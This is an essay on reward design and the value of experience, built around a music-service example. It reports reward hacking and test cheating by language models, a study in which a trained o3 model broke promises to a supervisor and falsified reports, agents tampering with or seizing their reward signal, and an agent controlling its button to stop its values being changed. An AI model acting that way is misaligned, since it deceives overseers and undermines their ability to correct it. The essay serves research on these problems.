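Two listeners might play the same songs every evening, skip none of them and give each one five stars. One is deeply moved, while the other feels nothing and rates the songs out of habit. They might even both say that they had heard an hour of excellent music. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a similar example from Lewis, in which two people share the concept of an hour and agree that it lasted sixty minutes, although it felt long to one and short to the other.

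If the listeners have only behaved alike so far, a new question or a week without the service may reveal a difference. Suppose instead that no test could ever tell them apart. Someone who demands public evidence may call the supposed difference meaningless. Lewis also thought that a reality was meaningless if no experience could in principle confirm or disconfirm it. But each listener's own experience bears on her case, so Lewis can still say that the listeners differ. The designer can't treat them differently, because any rule for doing so would need a difference that a test could detect.

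The difference might still affect which playlist the designer should give to both. Suppose that a playlist of old favourites would give the first listener 10 units of enjoyment and the second none, while a more varied playlist would give them 7 and 6. Both listeners would finish every song on either playlist, so the number of completions would be no guide to which is better. Total enjoyment would be higher with the varied playlist, at 13 units rather than 10. Adding the two listeners' enjoyment fits Lewis's proposal to assess value to several people as if one person had all their experiences. John Rawls objected that this mistakes impersonality for impartiality. Someone who agrees with him might still prefer the varied playlist, because both listeners would get some enjoyment from it. Either reason for choosing it depends on the designer having some basis for the figures. Without one, the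 distinction clarifies what is at stake but doesn't help the designer choose a playlist.

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), reverses the case of the painting. Nozick imagined a person floating in a tank while electrodes in her brain gave her any experience she liked, such as that of writing a great novel. A music lover could have the experience of a superb concert although nobody was playing. On Lewis's theory, this experience would be as good in itself as an identical one in a concert hall. But no concert would exist to have inherent value, and the machine would have only instrumental value.

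Nozick thought that we would refuse to plug in because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experiences. Some critics reply that people may refuse because they are attached to the life they already have. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people in 2010 to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along, many chose to stay. The example is therefore not decisive against Lewis, but it does show that observing satisfaction wouldn't answer every question about design. The machine's operator might know exactly how good the concert feels to the music lover and still not know whether being in the tank is good for her.

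### Better songs or a different listener

A simple formula helps to show when the distinction should affect a music service. For a song that the service recommends:

P(enjoyed) = P(heard) × P(able to enjoy | heard) × P(pleases | heard and able)

The vertical bar means "given that". The last factor roughly measures the song's inherent value for listeners who can enjoy music. The product estimates how often a recommendation leads to an experience with intrinsic value, but not how good that experience is.

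If the first two factors are the same for every song, ranking songs by the last factor gives the same order as ranking them by the product. This is usually the case when a service picks the next song for an attentive listener who is capable of enjoying it. A designer who wants to play the listener the song that is best for her and one who wants to give her the best experience should then choose the same song, whether or not they call the goal "intrinsic value".

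The two rankings can differ when some songs are less likely to be heard. Suppose everyone concerned can enjoy music. One song would please 80% of those who heard it, but it is so hard to find in the app that only 10% of listeners who get the recommendation play it. Another would please 60%, and half of the listeners who are recommended it play it. Recommending the first song has a 0.08 probability of leading to an enjoyable hearing, and recommending the second has a 0.30 probability. A designer who rewards only the quality of the catalogue might acquire more songs like the first, while one who cares about the experiences should start by making that song easier to find.

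For the listener with anhedonia, the second factor is zero, so a better catalogue can't give her any enjoyment. Treatment might, but it has to come from a doctor, not the designer. The designer can at least stop counting her indifference as evidence against the songs.

A music service could also raise a listener's enjoyment by changing her instead of the music. It might teach her to follow the voices in a fugue, so that she enjoys music that used to bore her. It might play her dull songs for months, until a mediocre one comes as a relief. At the extreme, it might offer an implant that makes traffic noise delightful. An agent that learns by trial and error might start changing its listeners even if its designer didn't intend it to.

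If the reward depends only on how satisfied the listener feels at the end, all three alterations could score as well as better songs. That is unacceptable, because the months of dull music seem to be a bad way to make her happy. Rewarding only the quality of the songs, judged by their effect on the listener as she was at the start, would give the alterations no credit. That is also unacceptable, because the lesson on fugues seems to benefit her.

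Lewis's ethics helps somewhat, because it includes a principle of prudence: "Be concerned about yourself in future and on the whole." Applied on the listener's behalf, this principle counts the dull months as well as the relief that follows them. The implant is harder to judge. If it gave her decades of real delight with no loss of other experiences, Lewis's theory of value would provide no grounds for objecting. An objection would have to come from his separate account of what is right, for instance if the service had altered her without her consent, or from a theory on which something besides experience is good for her.

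The designer can sometimes make these decisions without measuring enjoyment. The team usually knows whether it has commissioned a new recording, a listening lesson or an implant. But it may not know whether a song is doing better because more people can now find it, because it suits them, or because months of using the service have changed what they like.

### The listener's knowledge of her own satisfaction

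The defence of the distinction has relied on the listener being able to observe her own satisfaction. This becomes doubtful over long periods, because she can never observe the whole period at once. Dividing the period into parts wouldn't remove the difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis thought that a person could also make mistakes when valuing each part of a life and calculating its contribution to the whole.

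Carter, writing in 1975, also points out that an experience may go on affecting later experiences until the end of a person's life. Its final assessment would therefore have to wait until her life was over, when she could no longer make it. Carter still thinks it worthwhile to judge parts of a life by the standard of the whole, even though nobody can ever complete the judgment.

Suppose a listener falls in love in June and plays one song constantly. By December the relationship is over and she can't bear to hear the same recording. If a service then updates its record of her tastes, the new record reflects the song's present value to her. It doesn't show that she was wrong about her enjoyment in June. The value of those June evenings to her life as a whole is still undecided, because in ten years she may be grateful for them.

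Memory can mislead her about the feelings themselves. Sprigge observes that people who go a long time without serious pain more or less forget what it is like, and people who have been gloomy for a while may half forget pleasure. A listener who is low in December might therefore underrate how much she enjoyed the music in June, even if she reports her memories honestly.

Someone could use these doubts to revive part of the collapse argument. The designer can't observe the listener's satisfaction over the year, and it now seems the listener can't fully observe it either. How serious this is depends on whether evidence has to rest on something certain. Lewis thought it did, writing that "if anything is to be probable, something must be certain". In 1952 Nelson Goodman replied that the starting points for evidence need only some initial credibility, which later experience can raise or lower.

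Goodman's view suits the listener's situation better. Her memories of the year can be evidence of how she felt, even though some of them are wrong, and the designer has no such memories. If she rated music five stars in June but says in December that the year's music gave her no satisfaction, each report is a reason for the designer to doubt the other.

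## Is the reward signal the goal, evidence of the goal, or only a training force?

A designer who builds a reward signal from fallible reports, such as the listener's verdicts in June and December, could adopt the evidential reading and treat the signal as evidence of a hidden quantity that the agent should maximise. Reinforcement learning textbooks follow the constitutive reading, in which the agent should maximise the signal itself. More recently, some researchers have argued that the signal is only a force that changes the agent during training, and that nobody should assume the agent will pursue either the signal or anything it might be evidence of.

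### Reward as the goal

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which describes an agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". Sutton's proposal that all goals amount to maximising an expected sum of rewards is known as the reward hypothesis. If it is true, a designer could in principle express any goal as a reward.

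Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning sequences of events, and between gambles over histories. They prove that a reward function can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions. Four come from the economic theory of rational choice. Designers must be able to compare any two histories, if only to be indifferent (completeness), and their preferences must not run in a circle (transitivity). If they prefer A to B, they must also prefer a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C (independence). If they rank B between A and C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good to them as B (continuity). The fifth condition, which the paper adds, concerns time. Placing the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them, by a factor γ from 0 to 1 that depends on the step,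 but may not reverse it. When all five hold, the value of a step t followed by a history h is

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for that step alone.

Ordinary goals can break these conditions. If a listener wants a fast song after a slow one and a slow song after a fast one, her goal breaks the fifth condition, because changing the first song reverses which song she prefers second. Adding the previous song to the state fixes this, as a similar addition did for Lewis's symphony.

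A limit on distress, which a service for people with dementia might well need, is harder to represent with a reward function. Suppose a designer wants as much enjoyment as possible, provided that expected distress does not exceed 1. Playlist A gives 5 units of enjoyment and 1 of distress, and playlist B gives 8 and 2. The designer prefers A, because B breaks the limit. Playlist C gives 4 units of enjoyment and no distress. A coin flip between A and C has an expected enjoyment of 4.5 and an expected distress of 0.5, while a coin flip between B and C has 6 and 1. Both gambles respect the limit, so the designer now prefers the gamble between B and C. This violates independence, so no single reward function can represent the goal.

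Abel and colleagues are more troubled by completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. Some philosophers think that happiness and justice cannot be compared, or that there is no common scale for a walk on the beach and a breakfast. A designer who doubts that a listener's enjoyment can be compared with her wish for human performers would still have to decide how much of one makes up for a loss of the other before writing a reward function.

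The constitutive reading fits games best. Aronowitz's *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* uses the example of tic-tac-toe, where a win earns a point, a draw nothing and a loss a negative point. It would be odd to ask what hidden quantity the score is evidence of, because anyone can check the board, and a latent variable that always equalled the score would add nothing to the explanation.

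According to Aronowitz, the most straightforward theory identifies reward with value, but this theory is incomplete. In her main example, a woman named Masha has given up the religious law she grew up with, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" rather than "spicy or mild?". Some of her old values survive in the way she divides up her options. Similarly, if a music service's states don't record whether a performer is human, no reward defined on those states can favour human performers, so the designer has settled part of the goal before choosing any reward.

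### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx developed the evidential reading in a May 2026 talk at the University of Massachusetts Amherst about what, if anything, plays the part of reward in people and other animals. Whatever plays that part must be simple enough for an innate mechanism to produce, since it drives learning from the start. It must also be what the creature is ultimately trying to achieve.

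One candidate for the goal is the set of signals that food, sex and bodily harm trigger innately. These signals are simple enough, but if they are the goal, then science, love and greatness are only means to triggering them, and the best possible life would be pressing a button that constantly triggers them. People regard such behaviour, for example compulsive doomscrolling, as pathological and can resist it on reflection.

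The other candidate is the achievement of goals that people acquire and then pursue for their own sake, such as proving the Goldbach conjecture or seeing their children flourish. The difficulty is explaining where these goals come from. Acquiring a goal looks like learning, but learning in this framework requires an existing target, which the goal was supposed to provide. Proving a conjecture is also very different from tasting sugar, and it is hard to see how both could play the same role in the learning rule.

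De Font-Reaulx argues that innate signals drive learning by giving evidence about a latent quantity called basic value, which is the target. Similarly, in perception, light from an object produces a signal on the retina, which the brain uses to represent the object's distance rather than the retina itself. Other evidence can also change what someone wants. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, even before tasting it, because the label is also evidence about its basic value.

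The theory is new, and its formal model comes from an appendix to the talk. De Font-Reaulx's CV (2025) lists a related paper in progress, *What Stands to Desire as Perception Stands to Belief?*, but no published paper on reward as evidence.

In that model, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The agent never observes θ. After each step it receives an observation o, whose probability depends on the step and on θ. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each possible θ, updates these probabilities after each observation, and uses them to weight the average value on which it acts. If its model of the observations is correct and the evidence is not systematically misleading, its probabilities concentrate on the true θ.

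The agent doesn't have to be Bayesian. It can put o where r used to stand in the temporal-difference update, and under standard conditions its estimates still converge on the right values if

E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ(s, a, s′)

In words, the signal may be wrong on any given occasion, but for each kind of step it must be right on average.

### Noise averages out and bias does not

Suppose hearing a certain song is worth exactly 1 to a listener, but the signal is 2 or 0 with equal probability, so no single signal is correct. If the agent uses a step size of 1/n on the nth play, its estimate is the average of all the signals so far. For example, if the first four signals are 2, 0, 0 and 2, the estimates are 2, 1, 0.67 and 1. The typical error is 1 divided by the square root of the number of plays, or about 0.1 after 100 plays and 0.01 after 10,000.

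Adding a constant 0.5 to every signal changes the estimates from the same four plays to 2.5, 1.5, 1.17 and 1.5, and the average settles at 1.5. After 10,000 plays the random error is still only about 0.01, but the agent's estimate remains about 0.5 too high.

The damage depends on where the bias falls. If every song gets the extra 0.5 and the agent only has to pick the next one, the ranking stays the same and the bias does no harm. If only familiar songs get it, a familiar song worth 1 scores 1.5 and ranks above a new one worth 1.2. Even a uniform bias does harm when the agent also decides how long to keep playing. Ten songs worth −0.2 each total −2, so the listener would be better off with silence. With the bias, each song scores 0.3 and the session scores 3, so the agent keeps playing.

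De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a creature whose target is healthy eating and whose signal is sugar. More meals won't correct the mismatch. The condition is hard for a music service to check because it compares the signal with u_θ, which only the listener can observe.

### Doubt about the signal and irreversible choices

De Font-Reaulx had named the two readings earlier, in a comment on Steven Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025), a forum post about which reward functions might produce well-behaved agents. De Font-Reaulx also claimed there that an agent unsure whether its signal is accurate has a reason to avoid irreversible actions, since later evidence may show that what seemed valuable was not.

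For example, a service is considering whether to permanently delete a listener's old playlists. Based on its signal, the service estimates a 70% probability that she is tired of them. Deleting them gains 2 units if she is and loses 3 if she isn't, so deleting them now has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5. The service could instead hide them for a month, find out whether she is tired of them, and delete them only if she is. This has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, minus the loss from waiting. If that loss is 0.2, the reversible option is worth 1.2, compared with 0.5 for deleting them now.

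Most of that advantage comes from what the agent learns while it waits. If hiding the playlists for a month would reveal nothing, the agent only loses 0.2 by waiting and should delete them today, however doubtful it is. It should also delete them today if waiting would lose it more than 0.9. So doubt favours reversible actions when the agent expects better evidence and the loss from waiting for it is small enough. This is plausible when the outcome is merely delayed, as when it takes 60 days to judge a new podcast, but much less plausible when the designer will only ever have more of the same reports.

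Uncertainty about what its reward measures can also give an agent a reason to do something drastic. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, a 2020 paper on cautious agents, considers an agent that doesn't know whether its reward measures what its operators want or just the number someone types at a keyboard. The paper points out that an ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard to learn which hypothesis is true. It proposes a pessimistic agent instead, which judges each action by the least favourable of the hypotheses it takes seriously. This agent would score seizing the keyboard badly, because the action achieves nothing if the reward measures what the operators want.

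### Reward as a training force

On both readings, the agent is trying to maximise something the reward defines or indicates. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) denies that training generally produces such an agent. The claim is clearest for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the agent's policy directly, and a later note limits the essay to these methods.

Suppose an agent plays either a fast song or a slow one, and chooses the fast song with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−w), where w is an adjustable number. At w = 0, p is 0.5. The agent plays a fast song, the listener finishes it, and the reward is 1. REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient rule, then adds α × reward × (1 − p) to w. With a learning rate α of 1, w rises to 0.5 and p to 0.62. A reward of 0 would have left w unchanged. The reward is a multiplier in this update, and the agent has no access to it when picking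 the next song, so it affects that choice only by having made a fast song more likely.

Turner says reward "chisels" patterns of thought into an agent. When someone enjoys eating pizza with friends, the reward strengthens whatever thoughts led there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If none of those thoughts were about reward, no thoughts about reward get stronger. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. In this example, it would take the reward without the pizza. An agent could become a reward optimizer if it had already been thinking about reward, but Turner saw no reason to expect this by default.

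Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce agents that seek reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures whose aim is genetic fitness. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as strongly as seeking reward.

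Mathematical guarantees that learning converges on the policy with the most reward don't show that a real agent will seek reward either, because they assume that the agent tries every action. A real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. If the guarantees applied to people, Turner says, anyone with access to an extremely rewarding drug on the far side of the world would end up travelling there to take it. Turner makes an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition computes which actions will bring the most reward.

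Writers disagree about how many real systems resemble the exception. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the pseudonymous writer gwern, who argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Byrnes takes a middle position, arguing that most algorithms produce an agent that maximises reward after unlimited time in a finite environment that the agent has fully explored. Outside those conditions, Byrnes writes, whether the agent maximises reward depends on the algorithm.

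Byrnes is interested in agents that plan using a learned value function. Such an agent can turn down something its reward function would score highly. Many people, for example, avoid addictive drugs because their learned values count against taking them, even though the drugs would be rewarding. Some go further and take naltrexone, which in effect edits their reward function to agree with those values. This is wise from the person's point of view, but an engineer who wrote the reward function would see it as the agent tampering with that function.

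Byrnes also thinks that continued training tends to push an agent's motives closer to the reward function, until they fit even its mistakes. Stopping training early would leave some of those mistakes unlearned, but the agent's motives would then depend on what it happened to encounter first. In a music service, for example, early training might favour songs that listeners both enjoy and finish, so the policy could fit either goal. Once the data include many listeners who leave the room while songs play, further training favours whatever gets songs finished.

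### Reward-seeking in trained language models

By 2025, language models often passed programming tests by cheating, for example by writing the expected answers into the code. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner argues that these models were finding unintended ways to satisfy the task, which is different from seeking reward for its own sake. When the AI company Anthropic gave a model the chance to rewrite its own reward function in an experiment, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

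Turner also withdrew one of the original arguments, which assumed that an agent acquires its main goals before it knows what reward is. That may be true of children, but a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now gives reward optimisation a higher probability than in 2022, but still does not expect it.

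Some readers doubted that the distinction matters much. One replied that a model can do whatever the untampered reward function would score highly without seeking a high score for its own sake, and that this is nearly as worrying. For example, a music agent that plays songs to the end in empty rooms does the listener no good, whatever its goal is.

The best test so far is by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on different sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to promise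 a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then complete a programming task that was hard to finish without it.

A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. The late version showed a similarly large gap in a second test, where it could falsify a report. Across 14 programming evaluations, it also sided with the grader more strongly than the early version did on trivial matters such as single or double quotation marks. The change over training was small when the documents set users against leadership and no grader was involved, so the model probably had not just become more responsive to documents of any kind. On some evaluations, though, the trend was weak or uncertain.

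These results count against a strong form of the training-force view, on which reward instills habits and the trained agent has no interest in where the reward came from. They don't show that the model values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as sensitivity to beliefs about what the grader rewards, and they say their measure can't distinguish a model that wants approval as an end from one that wants it as a means, for instance to avoid modification. The test also didn't offer a high number with no task attached, which Turner's definition requires.

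### From natural minds to designed agents

De Font-Reaulx defines basic value as whatever quantity a mind represents and regulates its motivation by. An imaginary man called Kurt optimises for holiness, and this explains his behaviour even if nothing in the world is holy. A theory of motivation can allow that, but a designer needs the hidden parameter θ to correspond to the listener's actual satisfaction, and labelling it "satisfaction" does not ensure this. The designer has to specify which hypotheses about her the agent will consider and what data to expect if each were true. Evolution may have done something comparable for animals, but nobody has done it for the music service.

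The comparison with perception also weakens, because a service can check clicks and reports of enjoyment only against more clicks and reports. Someone who misjudges the distance of a cup, by contrast, can discover the mistake by reaching for it. De Font-Reaulx says that people can discount a misleading reward, as they discount an optical illusion once they know its source, and they know the source because they have other ways of checking.

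Byrnes argued in the thread that the reward function is whatever function occupies a certain slot in the code, and that how humans interpret it makes no difference to what the code will do. Byrnes asked for one algorithm in which reward constitutes the goal and one in which it is evidence of the goal. De Font-Reaulx named ordinary temporal-difference learning as an example of the first. For the second, De Font-Reaulx described an agent that maximises θ and observes r = θ + ε, where ε is random noise that averages zero, but could not name a well-known algorithm that fits. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers a person's reward function while working with that person, uses similar ideas.

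Byrnes has a point, because the temporal-difference update is the same whether the signal is written as r or o. Two designers could run identical programs and disagree about whether the signal was the goal or evidence of the goal. The two interpretations lead to different behaviour only if the agent has a model of how the signal arises and can therefore conclude that a signal is uninformative.

Suppose the agent's prior probability is 1% that the music service's completion log has jammed and records every song as finished. The listener normally finishes 60% of songs, so a working log would show 20 finished songs in a row with a probability of 0.6^20, or about 0.00004, while a jammed log would certainly show them. After 20 finished songs in a row, the odds are roughly 276 to 1 that the log has jammed, and the agent can disregard the 20 completions. Given the same data, a temporal-difference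 agent would raise its estimate of all 20 songs, as would a Bayesian agent whose designer had never thought of jammed logs.

Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce this kind of discounting where it matters most. If the late version of o3 had treated the grader's approval only as evidence of what its developers wanted, documents stating that the leadership wanted honesty should have outweighed that approval. Mostly they did not, though the model was capable of the inference. In preliminary experiments, Højmark and colleagues taught models only one party's preferences, and some inferred what another party wanted. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law favoured a coding style, reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. It treated the law as evidence of the leadership's wishes because training had already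 made pleasing the leadership its target. Training on a grader's scores doesn't obviously give an agent any target beyond the grader's approval.

A Bayesian agent with the wrong model of its signal may be worse off than one with no model. If the agent assumes the noise averages zero when it actually averages 0.5, its probabilities concentrate on a value that is 0.5 too high. In the earlier example, after 10,000 plays the agent would put the song's value at 1.5, give or take 0.01, and treat the true value of 1 as practically impossible. With its doubt gone, it would stop preferring reversible actions, even though its estimate was still wrong.

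### Seizing the signal

Wireheading means taking control of the reward signal instead of doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes it from other kinds of reward hacking. An agent that plays songs to empty rooms exploits a poor measure, which the designer can replace with a better one. An agent that edits the log so that every song counts as finished is interfering with the measurement. A better measure would not prevent this, so the designer has to stop the agent from controlling the signal.

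On the constitutive reading, where the reward signal is the goal, an agent that can tamper with its reward should do so. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, puts an agent in a small grid where one tile lets it alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads as about 10^16, far more than it can get anywhere else in the grid. The paper calls wireheading "almost by definition" the most rational course for an agent that wants to maximise reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own, with a reward function that always returns the maximum.

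Games suit the constitutive reading best, but only as long as nobody tampers with the score. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a chess agent that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one makes its sensors report a win. A defender of the constitutive reading can reply that the goal was always to win on the board, whatever number arrives. The designer surely meant that, but it makes the number a report about the board, which can be false.

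On the training-force view, an agent wireheads if its training has made it likely to. Turner imagines a robot that a person trains by pressing a button whenever it puts away trash. The robot may come to understand what the button does. But its training has strengthened thoughts about trash, and it can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the trash where it is, so it has a reason not to press. Turner advises keeping the button away from the robot until it can foresee this, because an early accidental press would make the robot more likely to press it again. The researcher Quintin Pope remarked to Turner that even a robot with no interest in reward might want to control the button, to stop anyone from changing its values.

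De Font-Reaulx argues that a rational agent that treats reward as evidence of its goal would not wirehead, because it would only be manufacturing misleading evidence about that goal. Everitt and Hutter had shown ten years earlier that treating reward as evidence is not enough to prevent wireheading. Their agent treats reward as evidence of an unknown utility function and tries to maximise that function. Unless the designer adds a restriction, it values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser would, so it wireheads too.

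Suppose the music service's agent can either play jazz, which the listener enjoys with a probability of 70%, or rewrite the log so that it always reports a reward of 1. Playing jazz is worth 0.7. The agent assigns a total probability of 1% to utility functions that value a rewritten log at 1, and the remaining 99% to functions that value it at 0. It predicts that after rewriting the log it will see a reward of 1. Because it takes rewards at face value, it also predicts that only the utility functions in the 1% will fit what it sees. Based on those later beliefs, rewriting the log is worth 1, which is more than 0.7, so the agent rewrites the log.

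The mistake is in the model of the signal, and in de Font-Reaulx's framework the designer can correct it by specifying that a rewritten log will show 1 whatever the listener feels. The 1 then carries no information about the listener, so the probability that the listener is satisfied stays at 1%, and rewriting the log is worth 0.01. But the designer would have to anticipate every way of tampering, and the agent might find one the designer missed.

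Everitt and Hutter's solution avoids the need for such a list. For each action, their agent predicts how likely each reward is and how likely the true utility is to have that value. For jazz, both predictions give a 70% chance of a 1. For rewriting the log, the first gives 100% and the second 1%. The agent may take only actions for which the two predictions agree, so it cannot rewrite the log. The rule expresses the sensible idea that deciding to look should not by itself change what one expects to find. Everitt and Hutter compare tampering to looking in the fridge for milk while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes. They prove that, under this restriction, the agent judges actions by their expected utility and has no incentive to corrupt the signal.

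The proof covers an agent that acts once, and how to construct the two sets of predictions reliably was still an open problem. The proof also assumes that, before any tampering, the reward equals the true utility of what has happened. A chess judge can come close to meeting this assumption, but the completion log can't, because it records a 1 when a song ends in an empty room, even if nobody has tampered with it. An agent that followed Everitt and Hutter's rule perfectly would leave the log alone, but it would still treat that 1 as true utility and learn that playing songs in empty rooms is valuable.

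## Rewarding the causes of satisfaction instead of the satisfaction

The designer could reward things that tend to cause enjoyment rather than signs of it, such as the listener finishing a song. These causes include a clear recording in a style she likes, played at a comfortable volume when she is usually at home. The reward would then track the song's inherent value, in Lewis's sense, and the instrumental value of whatever brings it to her.

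Rewarding the causes lets the team inspect a recording before anyone hears it, instead of waiting 60 days for a result. The team can also check the volume for a listener with dementia who cannot report distress. The agent gets feedback at every step, which usually makes learning easier.

In their textbook, Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding the causes of satisfaction, arguing that a reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how. But there is experimental evidence that rewarding causes can help, even when the designer can measure exactly what she wants.

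### When the designer's own measure makes a poor reward

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separate two functions that most designers treat as one. The designer judges an agent's whole life by a fitness function F, such as the amount of food it eats. The agent learns from a reward function r, which can be different. The optimal reward function is

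r* = arg max_r E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of an agent that learns from r in a randomly drawn environment, and the expectation averages over environments and histories. The candidates for r include the fitness-based reward, which rewards the agent for fitness, so the optimal reward does at least as well and might do better.

Singh and colleagues put a simulated agent in a 6 × 6 grid with boxes in two of its corners. A closed box contained food. When the agent opened it, the box stayed half-open for one step, and the agent could eat during that step before the food escaped. An open box closed again with a probability of 0.1 per step. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and box status.

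In one version of the experiment, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and food was always available. In another, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, so its actions in that half could only raise its fitness later. The best fitness-based reward for the longer life was 0.5 for having just eaten and −0.01 at all other times. The best reward overall was also positive for eating, but it gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. Opening a box therefore reduced the penalty for being hungry, so the agent opened boxes even while they were empty and had already learned where to go when the food arrived.

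The agent also learned to run back and forth between the boxes. This was the better strategy because an open box took ten steps on average to close, and the walk to the other box was usually shorter. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box. Some reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat, so rewarding a cause helped only when the reward was the right size.

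A foraging experiment produced a much larger difference. A simulated bird looked for a worm that was at the end of one of three corridors. It could see the worm only when it was in the same square, and whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. Besides a reward for eating, the bird could receive a bonus for actions it had not taken recently. The bonus was a weight multiplied by 1 − 1/c, where c was the number of steps since the bird had last taken that action in that place. It was therefore zero for an action the bird had just taken and 0.9 times the weight for one it had last taken ten steps earlier. The table gives averages over 200 sampled environments.

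| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on neglected actions | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

A bird that got reward only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. It planned as if only what it could currently observe mattered, so it kept expecting worms where it had found them before and got stuck. The bonus for neglected actions kept other birds searching all the corridors.

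Singh and colleagues conclude that rewards of this kind make up for the agent's limitations. The agents in the grid with the boxes didn't live long enough to learn the best policy, and the bird had a faulty model of its world. Given unlimited time, a suitable learning method and an unchanging environment, the agents with the boxes would have done fine with a simple reward for eating.

A music agent has limitations too, and a bonus for music the listener hasn't heard lately might help it find songs she loves. But Singh and colleagues chose the best of 54,000 reward functions by measuring how much food the agents ate, and the designer of a music service can't count how many songs the listener enjoyed. If the designer used questionnaire answers instead, the same search would find the reward that most improved those answers. The experiments therefore support rewarding causes when someone can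 measure the intended result well enough to choose the reward, even if the agent never receives that measurement.

### Why people enjoy eating

Animals are an example of the same arrangement. Natural selection favours whatever leads to more descendants, but animals also pursue food, warmth and play. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the example of an animal that spits out a bitter berry. Its sense of taste stands in for natural selection, which would otherwise eliminate animals that eat poisonous fruit.

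Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why creatures don't simply want descendants and work out the rest. In their model, a creature can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. Accepting changes its probability of success, meaning survival and reproduction, by Δ. The creature doesn't know Δ and acts on an estimate, δ. It gets a utility of 1 from success and a utility of y from the act of accepting, so it accepts when y + δ > 0. The value of y that makes success most likely satisfies

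E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

The creature should be undecided exactly when accepting and rejecting are equally good on average, given its estimate. If it always judges its chances correctly, the best y is zero, so it doesn't need to enjoy eating. A creature that fully understood the world would do best by caring only about descendants.

Suppose a music agent compares an unfamiliar song with an old favourite. It estimates that choosing the unfamiliar song changes the chance of enjoyment by δ, but the true change averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. When the agent estimates that the unfamiliar song is 20 percentage points less likely to be enjoyed, the two songs are equally likely to be enjoyed on average. The best bonus for unfamiliar songs is therefore 0.2.

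The size of this bonus depends on the agent's error, not on how good the songs are. As Samuelson and Swinkels point out, people would need no special taste for courtship if they liked sex and knew what led to it. The bonus should depend on the error the agent makes in close decisions, which may differ from its average error. If the agent underrates unfamiliar songs when the choice is close, it should get the bonus even if it usually overrates them. For example, most unfamiliar songs might look 60 points better than the favourite when they are only 40 points better.

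This means the bonus can become harmful as the agent's estimates improve. If further training makes them exact but the designer leaves the bonus in place, the agent will play an unfamiliar song even when the listener is up to 20 points less likely to enjoy it than a familiar one. People have a similar problem with food, since appetites that suited scarcity make it hard to eat sensibly when food is abundant.

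One bonus may not suit every setting either. A creature may know a lot about the dangers of today's hunt but very little about the risk of famine next year. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that its own judgment should therefore count for more when it decides whether to hunt than when it decides whether to eat a steak that is already there. A single utility for steak can't give its judgment a different weight in each decision, which may be why a steak in front of us is so hard to resist. A music agent that understands a listener well in the evening but not in the morning would need a different bonus for each.

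### Whether an AI should aim at human reward

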